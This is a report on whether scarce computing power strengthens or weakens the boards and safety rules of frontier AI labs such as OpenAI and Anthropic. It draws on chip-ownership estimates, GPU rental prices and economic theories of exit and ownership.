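# Compute Scarcity and the Enforcement of AI Labs' Internal Governance

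## What are AI labs' internal rules, and why might computing power decide whether they hold?

Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that develop the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all depend on compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. The word can mean the number of calculations a task takes, the chips alone, or everything from the chips and their software to the cabling and cooling of a data centre, as Vipra and Myers West note in *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many small calculations at the same time. Labs need them for training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and for inference, when the finished model answers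 questions. One answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than the training did.

Many labs rent most of this equipment from cloud providers, which are companies that rent out compute in their data centres. The largest owners of data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) are called hyperscalers. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report from the British think tank Common Wealth, explains that renting is attractive because it turns a huge purchase into a bill that rises and falls with use. But it also leaves the lab's most important tool in another company's data centres. That company may also be an investor in the lab, as Microsoft is in OpenAI. Google DeepMind's position is different because its parent company owns the data centres.

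In this report, compute is scarce when customers who can pay still have to wait or go without, and the seller chooses whom to serve.

### The rules, and who may act on them

A lab's internal governance is the set of bodies and rules that determine what it may build and release. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company and can dismiss its chief executive. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that the profit motive would restrain them enough, so they built more elaborate structures. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests.

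According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business and can replace them at any time. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement the state reached with OpenAI when the company restructured, the directors may consider only the mission, and not investors' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Rules like these are mission constraints, which bind a lab to a stated purpose even when this loses it money or slows it down.

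Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

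A company's legal charter is the certificate that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights. OpenAI also uses the name Charter for a published statement of principles, which contains an unusually demanding promise. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and would start helping it.

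A safety policy is more practical. It sets out which risks staff must test for and what happens after a bad result. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a group of staff assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee sits above them and can intervene. At Anthropic, it is less clear who has the final say over a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for leaving such decisions to the board.

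Some people outside the company can act too. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the business's mission or control, and a San Francisco court hears disputes over the agreement. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's SB 53 goes further and penalises a lab for breaking its own published safety framework, but the lab writes that framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to satisfy the statute. Not For Private Gain found it narrower than the Preparedness Framework, with omissions that include the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. If that reading is right, enforcing this commitment falls mainly to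 OpenAI's own officers and directors.

### A rule on paper and a rule that holds

A written rule consists of a text and a person with the right to act on it. To enforce the rule, someone also has to learn of the breach and be willing to act, and the resulting order has to stay in force despite the reaction of everyone it hurts.

Compute mainly affects that last step. Rules can fail earlier, for reasons that having more or fewer chips would not change. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's Foundation employs anyone to oversee the business, and the Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time board members, who may not hear of a problem in time. A rule may also lack an outside enforcer from the start. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are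 in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

Suppose a lab rents all its compute from one cloud provider, and its board orders a three-month delay to a training run because the safety tests are unfinished. The directors have the authority to do this and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. But if the sixty researchers who designed the run resign in protest and start much the same run at another company, the order will delay the lab but barely delay the work itself. Whether the researchers can do this depends partly on whether anyone will soon give them thousands of chips, perhaps tens of thousands.

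Now suppose that the researchers stay, but the cloud provider dislikes the delay because it sells the lab's models to its own customers. Its managers tell the directors that unless the run starts on time, the lab's capacity will go to someone else when the contract ends. The directors still have all their legal powers, but they may withdraw the order because the lab could otherwise have nothing to run its models on. Economists would say that the board keeps formal authority, the legal right to decide, but has lost real authority, the ability to enforce its decision. Boards can lose real authority in practice, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days.

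Computing power might decide whether a lab's rules hold because it is easier to control than the other things a lab needs. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains much of the difference. Chips are physical goods, so their owner can keep other people from using them. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from anyone. A researcher who resigns takes along years of know-how but loses access to the lab's data centre. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide and easy to count, and very few companies make or house them.

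Heim and colleagues were writing about governments, and their argument is somewhat weaker when applied to a board. A government can restrict chips for everyone under its jurisdiction, while a board can at most withhold the chips its own lab owns or rents. If the lab rents its chips, the cloud provider can also withhold them from the lab itself.

### Three separate claims

The idea that scarce compute decides whether internal rules hold is really three claims.

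- *The exit claim*: people who leave a lab need scarce compute to carry on their work, so scarcity strengthens the board.
- *The supplier claim*: whoever supplies scarce compute can overrule the board.
- *The ranking claim*: compute matters more than money, talent or law in deciding whether internal rules hold.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A lab that owned its data centres might face no threat from a supplier, while its departing researchers still had nowhere to go. Another lab might depend on its cloud provider even though its researchers could leave freely, perhaps because that provider had spare chips and wanted to hire them. If the exit claim and the supplier claim are both true, they have opposing effects, because the shortage that keeps staff at the lab also makes the supplier a greater threat to it. Which effect is larger depends on bargaining power,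 which economists have studied in other industries.

The exit claim fails if people who leave can get chips quickly, or if they don't need many. Heim and colleagues observe that the compute required to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling, so researchers who wanted only to rebuild last year's model would find it easier every year. The claim is most plausible for people who want to stay at the frontier, where the most capable models still take enormous amounts of compute. It doesn't apply to researchers who leave because they think the board is too lax, and who may not want to train a large model anywhere.

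The supplier claim holds only if the lab depends on its provider, the provider wants a different decision from the one the board made, the lab has no other source of computing power, and the board gives way because of that dependence. Little of this power could come from votes. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business after the restructuring, but the Foundation alone appoints the directors. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by what it calls strategic business partners. To overrule either board, a supplier would probably have to use other means, such as contract terms or an offer of jobs and chips to the lab's staff.

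The ranking claim is the hardest to test, because compute is difficult to separate from money, talent and law. Labs buy compute with money, and Vipra and Myers West quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on companies that had spent more than 80% of their total capital on it. Compute therefore counts as a separate force only where money cannot buy it in time. Talent is just as difficult to separate, because getting the most out of scarce hardware takes specialised knowledge, much of it tacit, according to Vipra and Myers West. A lab with more chips therefore needs more of the rare people who can use them. Law is also hard to separate, since it both gives a board its powers and makes a cloud contract binding.

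### Where the argument came from

The 2023 AI Now report is an early source for much of this, although it is about market power and hardly mentions boards. Vipra and Myers West explain that larger AI models trained with more compute tend to perform better, so demand for chips climbs steeply. Supply depends on a handful of companies, including Nvidia, which designs the leading chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes them, and the big cloud providers. Scarcity gives these companies power over everyone else, but it constrains even the largest companies. Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs as a risk in its 2023 annual report and was reportedly rationing hardware among its own teams. Vipra and Myers West also think cloud providers have a reason to release products before they are ready, to protect their position. If so, a provider would have a motive to oppose a cautious board.

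One of their examples is OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit to a for-profit partnership, which they attribute to its demand for compute and a shortage of cash after Elon Musk left. The case is suggestive, but it shows a lab changing its own structure to pay for compute, which is different from a supplier overruling a board. The shortage of cash could also explain much of the change on its own.

The dispute at OpenAI later that year brought boards into the discussion. In December 2023, Myers West, Amba Kak and Meredith Whittaker published an essay arguing that "there is no AI without Big Tech", a line quoted in The Nation. Common Wealth then stated the claim about suppliers more generally, arguing that a large technology company can control a smaller one it doesn't own, for example through cloud services.

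The closest published version of the whole argument is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. It introduces the "superstakeholder", a supplier or employee with a large stake in the lab's future profits. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from profit-seeking shareholders but not from superstakeholders, on whom AI start-ups are unusually dependent. This supports the supplier claim but is hard to reconcile with the exit claim, because the chapter treats scarce staff as a threat to the board, whereas the exit claim is that scarce compute restrains staff. The chapter also does not rank compute above talent.

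*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) instead puts money first, placing the basic conflict between investors who supply billions in the hope of profit and self-appointed guardians who may decide to sacrifice some of it. The AI Now Institute has revised its own account since 2023, and its *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes partnerships between labs and hyperscalers that used to rest on exclusivity and now rest increasingly on mutual dependence. This matters for the claim about suppliers because a provider that relies on a lab's payments and products would hurt itself by cutting the lab off, and the lab's directors would know that.

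## How scarce is frontier-scale computing power, and who controls it?

Whether a lab could replace a cloud provider that threatened to withhold chips depends on how much compute exists, who owns it and how many customers are already waiting. These conditions change quickly. OpenAI used about seventeen times as much compute at the end of 2025 as it had two years earlier, so evidence from 2023 needs checking against later figures.

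### From chip design to electricity

AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, also designs AI chips, as do Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a 2025 study by US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff, a lab could use the three cloud companies' chips only by renting them from the company that had designed them. That is starting to change. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, noted in April 2026 that the chip company Broadcom plans to sell Google's chips, called TPUs, to outside customers such as Anthropic. But a lab still cannot freely swap one designer's chips for another's, because CUDA, the widely used software for programming Nvidia's chips, does not work on any others.

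Some of the queues for computing power form in manufacturing. In early 2026 Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, was short of capacity for N3, one of its advanced chipmaking processes. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a simultaneous shortage of memory chips, which hold the data that AI processors are working on. Two common kinds were on course to cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. Server manufacturers then raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new projects as a result, which kept processors off the rental market.

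Servers need a building with cooling, fast networks and a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis found prices rising for data-centre space, fibre-optic cable and gas turbines that can generate the power. Installation also takes time. CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a newer cloud provider that specialises in AI), said in 2025 that it needed about three months after receiving hardware to start earning money from it, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

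These delays make a large difference to estimates of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold computing capacity equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The capacity actually running was equal to about 16 million H100s if chips took three months to enter service, or about 12 million if they took six. The delays could also grow. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report from December 2026, raises the possibility that chips will soon arrive faster than data centres can install them, in which case the longest wait would be for buildings and power.

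TSMC and the memory makers can hold back the whole industry, but it is mostly the companies that own the data centres that decide which lab gets the finished machines.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI compares chips by how many 8-bit calculations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) they can theoretically perform per second. Simply counting chips would mislead, because a new one can do the work of several old ones. By Epoch AI's measure, one Nvidia GB200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The conversion leaves out differences in memory and software, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

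Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides those chips among their owners. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between them using analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies.

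Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of these were its own TPUs, so it relies on Nvidia much less than the other hyperscalers do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's total sales at more than 13 million H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds of all AI compute sold. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

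The combined share of 71% is high, but it is split among five companies with separate interests. Meta is not a major cloud provider, so a lab that needs a very large amount of compute could approach the other four, as well as the neoclouds. The rise in concentration may also be slowing. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Even the largest owners sometimes have to wait for chips. According to an industry analyst cited by Epoch AI, a shortage of TPUs had forced Google to buy Nvidia's chips in large quantities.

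### Using chips and being able to reassign them

Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five labs had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the compute comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
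| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Allocated by Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Allocated by Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Allocated by SpaceX |

OpenAI may have used slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, though the estimated ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. OpenAI owns very little hardware, while DeepMind's parent company owns more than anyone else. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. The chips Google rents to Anthropic are not available to DeepMind, so Google has to choose between a paying customer and its own lab.

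The figure for OpenAI is one of the better supported. The company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from these figures by assuming that the chips OpenAI added resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. By this estimate, capacity grew from about 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, faster than power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

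Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, but OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity could also be wrong.

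A lab may be unable to reassign some of the compute that runs its models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its cloud customers from its own data centres, and doing so may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI cannot simply move those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI does count the compute that cloud providers use to serve Anthropic's models to their customers, because Anthropic pays for it. That compute was perhaps a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025, so Anthropic may be able to redirect somewhat less than the table suggests.

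A lab can reassign the rest, but doing so disrupts its other work. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference. If the board ordered the company to move much of that compute to safety research, customers would get slower answers or lower usage limits, and revenue would probably fall. Chips already used for research and training are the easiest to move.

### Prices as evidence of a shortage

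High prices, rationing and concentrated ownership tend to occur together, but they cause different problems. High prices exclude labs that lack money. Rationing can exclude a lab that has the money, because sellers prefer existing or larger customers. Concentrated ownership leaves a lab with few alternatives after a dispute with its provider, even when chips are cheap and plentiful.

The most useful long-running price series covers one-year rentals of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers each month and publishes the middle half of the prices they report. In the first half of 2023, the range was $2.70 to $3.40 per chip per hour. Prices then fell for more than two years, as expected for ageing hardware, and the midpoint reached $1.70 in October 2025. By March 2026 it had risen almost 40%, to $2.35. Many observers had expected prices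 to fall because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were arriving and offered cheaper computation. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a slightly higher range for April, $2.10 to $2.70, and shows that rentals without a contract had sold out in February.

The evidence for late 2026 comes from other indexes, which measure different kinds of price, so it cannot simply extend the one-year series. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn, a compute trading platform, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*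 (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 by the end of November. These measures differ too much for small movements to mean much, but the four-year-old H100 was clearly still expensive to rent.

The hourly price of the newer B200 also rose over the three months to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, contrasts rising GPU rental prices with falling prices for tokens, the small pieces of text by which labs charge their customers. A lab that rents chips and sells tokens therefore pays more for computing power while earning less per token.

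None of this proves that anyone was unable to get compute. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $206 million a year at $2.35 an hour each, compared with $149 million at $1.70. A well-funded start-up could pay the higher amount, so the price alone does not make compute an obstacle separate from money.

Customers also pay more for shorter contracts. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates from company disclosures that customers on contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million a year for each megawatt of capacity, while those who commit for five years pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. A new lab that cannot promise five years of payments may therefore pay two to four times as much as an established one for similar capacity.

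### Which customers get served

The best evidence of rationing comes from the cloud companies' internal files, which the FTC can demand. One provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, which it linked to "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts but could not commit to long contracts. Developers reported waits of several months that year. One told reporters that it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without prepaying or already having a contract with a major provider.

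The shortage continued into 2024, when even the largest sellers publicly acknowledged it. Microsoft told investors in July that its AI capacity was constrained. In October, Amazon said that almost everyone had less capacity than demand, mainly because of a shortage of chips.

These documents show that money alone did not always secure compute. They offer less evidence on whether a provider would use its position to influence a lab's decisions. The start-ups could not get compute because they were small and could not make long commitments, and the quoted passages give no sign that any provider disliked their policies. The FTC's staff also removed names and some details to protect confidential information, and did not know whether the provider had since become able to serve more start-ups.

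By early 2026, sellers were again in a very strong position. SemiAnalysis found that cloud providers could demand larger advance payments and longer contracts, and could choose their customers. Some neoclouds no longer rented out single servers. When the firm looked for just 64 GPUs of the H100's generation, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find chips and sells its price data to investors, so it knows this market firsthand but also has a commercial interest in it.

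The labs were part of the reason supply was tight. They were signing four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, and 100 megawatts is enough for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They also renewed their rentals of older chips, which might otherwise have gone to smaller customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the tight supply. So the same contracts may give a frontier lab plenty of computing power and make a new competitor wait for it.

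### Evidence against an extreme shortage

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five frontier labs in the table probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The labs' September medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the total if 16 million were running, or 51% if installation took longer and only 12 million were running. The labs' share was therefore likely below half, but this depends on how quickly the chips entered service.

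The remaining compute ran recommendation systems, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), smaller developers' products, and models for images or biology. A frontier lab could obtain some of it by outbidding the current users, but not immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In an illustration that Epoch AI itself calls naive, two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years, at which point they could no longer grow faster than the supply of chips and data centres.

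OpenAI's growth is also some evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute has held the leading labs back. Its compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. It might have grown faster with unlimited supply, but shortage has affected start-ups far more visibly than the labs whose internal rules matter most.

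More sellers have also appeared. SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and reportedly cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour after Anthropic returned some (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say that AI start-ups are quietly renting out surplus servers too. In November, new US restrictions on Chinese users' remote access to advanced chips freed more capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes the result as a sudden overhang of supply.

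That is hard to reconcile with the rising B200 prices, but both may be true of different parts of the market. Ornn recorded one small drop in rentals without a contract when the restrictions began. In the last week of November, the price of the B300, Nvidia's more expensive Blackwell chip, fell 5.7% while that of the B200 rose 4.7%. SpaceX's reduced price was still above the usual market rate for a B200. The market had probably loosened since the spring, when many sellers had nothing to offer, but there was no general surplus.

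The head of one neocloud estimated that the restrictions might return about one gigawatt of compute to the market, and did not expect an extraordinary glut. One gigawatt is a little over half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Not all of it would suit a frontier lab, because large training runs need thousands of chips joined by specialised networks. If the freed capacity is scattered among many data centres, it will help a small team that needs a few hundred chips more than a lab that wants to replace its main provider.

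## When does scarcity strengthen a board, and when does it weaken one?

A chip shortage can strengthen a board against its staff but weaken it against its cloud provider, and which effect is larger depends on bargaining. Economists and organisation scholars worked out most of the theory decades ago, using examples such as printing presses, an advertising agency and a luxury yacht. They were not writing about AI labs, so what their theories imply for a lab is inference. The values and probabilities given below for labs, researchers and cloud providers are invented for illustration, on an arbitrary scale.

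### When staff put up with a rule they dislike

People who dislike an organisation's decisions can leave, or they can stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He mostly assumed that people lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyal, while arguing takes time, effort and sometimes money. That assumption fits a shopper who switches brands much better than a frontier researcher, who leaves behind a cluster of chips, a team and often unvested shares.

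Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, instead treats exit as costly and assumes that an organisation's leaders can prevent it by changing policy. Voice is also costly, but it gives members a share of the gains from everyone staying. If this is right, the threat of departures can weaken a lab's rule even if no one resigns, because the directors soften it in advance. They have less reason to do so when staff have nowhere else to go.

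A small calculation shows where compute comes in. Suppose that staying under a disliked rule is worth s to a researcher. Leaving is worth p·v − c, where p is the chance of getting enough compute elsewhere, v is the value of the work with that compute, and c is the cost of moving. The researcher stays if s is at least as large as p·v − c, so the rule holds while

p ≤ (s + c) / v

With s = 70, v = 100 and c = 20, the threshold is 0.9. A researcher with an 80% chance of getting compute would stay, because leaving is worth only 60. If a backer offers to replace the shares the researcher would lose, cutting c to 5, the threshold falls to 0.75 and leaving becomes worth 75. The researcher now leaves, even though the supply of chips has not changed. Raising the chance of compute from 80% to 95% would have had the same effect as the backer's money, so the model does not support the claim that compute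 matters more than money. Which matters more depends on how large each obstacle is.

If s + c is larger than v, the threshold is above 1 and the researcher stays even when someone guarantees the chips. A lab can move towards this point by paying well or by granting shares only after several years of service. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, describe such delayed vesting as additional glue that holds an organisation together.

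A shortage can also make staying worse. If the lab runs short of chips, its researchers wait longer for their experiments, and s might fall from 70 to 50. With c back at 20, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.7. A researcher whose chance of compute elsewhere has fallen only slightly, from 80% to 75%, would now leave, even though chips have become scarcer everywhere. Scarcity therefore strengthens a board against its staff only if it hurts outsiders more than it hurts the lab. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests that it usually hurt outsiders more, since start-ups waited for chips while the largest labs kept growing.

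The formula also covers only whether people stay, not whether they comply. In a review of Hirschman's book, Zhang explains that an exit option can make objections much less likely to be heard, because a few talented people leave quickly and have less opportunity to raise problems with those who remain. In a shortage, a lab's most capable critics may instead stay and petition the directors, speak to journalists or work slowly on whatever the rule requires.

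### Why a group may leave when no member would

A researcher's work is usually worth more with familiar colleagues, so v rises with the number who leave together. Suppose v per person is 60 for someone who leaves alone, 100 in a group of twenty and 130 in a group of sixty. The other values are as before, with s = 70 and c = 20.

| Number who leave together | Value of the work to each person (v) | Rule holds while p is at most | Value of leaving if p = 0.8 |
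|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 (nobody leaves) | 28 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.90 | 60 |
| 60 | 130 | 0.69 | 84 |

With an 80% chance of compute, each of the sixty prefers to stay if the others stay and to leave if the others leave. Both outcomes are stable, but the lab can move from staying to leaving without any change in chips, pay or the rule if people start to expect their colleagues to go. An open letter with many signatures or a public offer to hire everyone could create that expectation. A rule that everyone had tolerated for a year may therefore become unenforceable over a weekend.

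The example assumes that sixty people can get compute as easily as one, which is doubtful because they would probably want a much larger cluster. If their chance of getting it fell to 60%, leaving would be worth 58 to each of them and they would stay. A large group is therefore a serious threat mainly when one company can take in all of its members, and few companies can.

How the lab organises its work also matters. *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) describes a watchmaker with a superior technique, in a town with room for only one watchmaking business. She employs two managers, who each produce 1 unit when working with her but only 0.75 with a stolen copy of her technique. If both report directly to her, they never learn to work with each other. A manager who left alone would produce 0.75 units against her 1 and lose the competition.

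Suppose instead that Ram reports to Pietro. Ram has learned to work only with Pietro and will leave with him. The two produce 1.5 together and the watchmaker produces 1 on her own, so Pietro's business beats hers. He pays Ram 0.375 and keeps 1.125, more than the 0.75 he would have earned by staying. But if the copied technique were less than half as productive as the original, Pietro would stay.

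At a lab, scarce compute can have the same effect as a poor copy, because a research leader may know everything about how the lab trains its models and still gain little from that knowledge without the chips to apply it. The example also suggests that a board is more exposed when a whole division's loyalty depends on one executive. The directors could reduce the danger by dealing directly with several research leaders, though Rajan and Zingales point out that subordinates in such flat structures have little power and so less reason to invest in skills that are useful only at their own firm.

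Rajan and Zingales's main historical case is Intel. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild Semiconductor to found it, shortly after a scientist in Moore's department had discovered a new way to make memory chips. They took knowledge and employees with them, and the technique became important to Intel's plans. Rajan and Zingales also cite Amar Bhidé's finding that people who had copied or modified an idea from an earlier job founded 71% of the companies on a list of young, fast-growing American firms. This shows that such departures are common among successful companies, but it doesn't measure how many people tried and failed. Most of those founders also presumably did not need a scarce cluster of chips.

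### Who can shut whom out

Finance has made many other departures easier. When institutional investors tried to curb the pay of Maurice Saatchi, the chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, he left and took key executives and important clients with him. The shareholders still owned the agency, but they had lost much of what made it valuable. Rajan and Zingales concluded in 2001 that cheap capital was making machines and buildings less important as a source of power, because managers could raise money together and buy their own. Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists worked, contrasts this with the large companies of the early twentieth century, where an employee obeyed "because he had little choice".

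Scarce chips partly reverse that change. If departing researchers can raise a billion dollars but need a year to turn it into a working cluster, a physical asset is again holding the organisation together. This is probably the best theoretical case for the exit claim. The claim should fail for a lab whose former employees can buy chips as easily as Saatchi could rent an office, because that lab is back in the situation of 2001, with no physical asset holding it together.

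However, many labs do not own the compute they use. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as simply the power to exclude others from using an asset. Workers who need a machine will act partly in its owner's interest, since they expect to bargain with the owner later. If a customer only buys a service from the owner, the workers tend to favour the owner over the customer.

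They illustrate this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the training costs, so the chef does not train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef gets half of the 240, or 120, which covers the training. Similarly, researchers might put less effort into a skill that only their own lab values if an outside owner of the chips could later claim part of the gain.

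For a lab that rents, however, the power to exclude is split between the lab and its cloud provider. The lab normally decides which of its researchers may use the machines during the contract, and the provider decides whether anyone at the lab may use them after it ends. On Hart and Moore's reasoning, staff should lean towards the lab's management early in a long contract and give more attention to the provider as renewal approaches. No published study seems to have tested this.

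Hart and Moore also note that an owner can dismiss particular workers, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A cloud provider without a controlling stake is in much the same position as that customer. It cannot dismiss the director who ordered a delay, but it can cut off the entire lab, which is a blunt threat, or try to hire the people it wants.

A board may not need to own chips to benefit from controlling them. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Rajan and Zingales argue that regulating access to a critical resource can work better than ownership, because the power people get from access depends more on whether they make the right investment. A board could apply this idea by reserving part of a rented cluster for safety tests. But Holmström objects in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own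 assets but not why firms do. This is a problem for inferring board control from ownership, because the owner or tenant of a lab's chips is a company, and its directors have to exercise its rights through executives who may disagree with them.

Contracts cannot settle all this in advance. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) give the example of a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of books from a printer and then wants more. If the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart call such leftover powers residual rights, and they define ownership as holding them.

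A lab's board might want to postpone a training run and use the chips three months later. If the contract doesn't cover this, the provider decides whether to allow it. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two companies can renegotiate at no cost, so they still reach the arrangement that is best for them jointly. If the delay is worth 30 to the lab and costs the provider 10, the lab buys it for somewhere between 10 and 30. Ownership affects how they split the gain and how much each was willing to invest beforehand.

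That result is less reassuring for a mission constraint, because much of the benefit of a safety delay may go to the public, who pay the lab nothing for it. The directors might value the delay at 30 and still lack the cash to offer 10, particularly if the lab is losing money. A rule that protects the lab's profits is therefore easier to defend in this kind of bargaining than one that protects the public.

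### Losing authority without a threat

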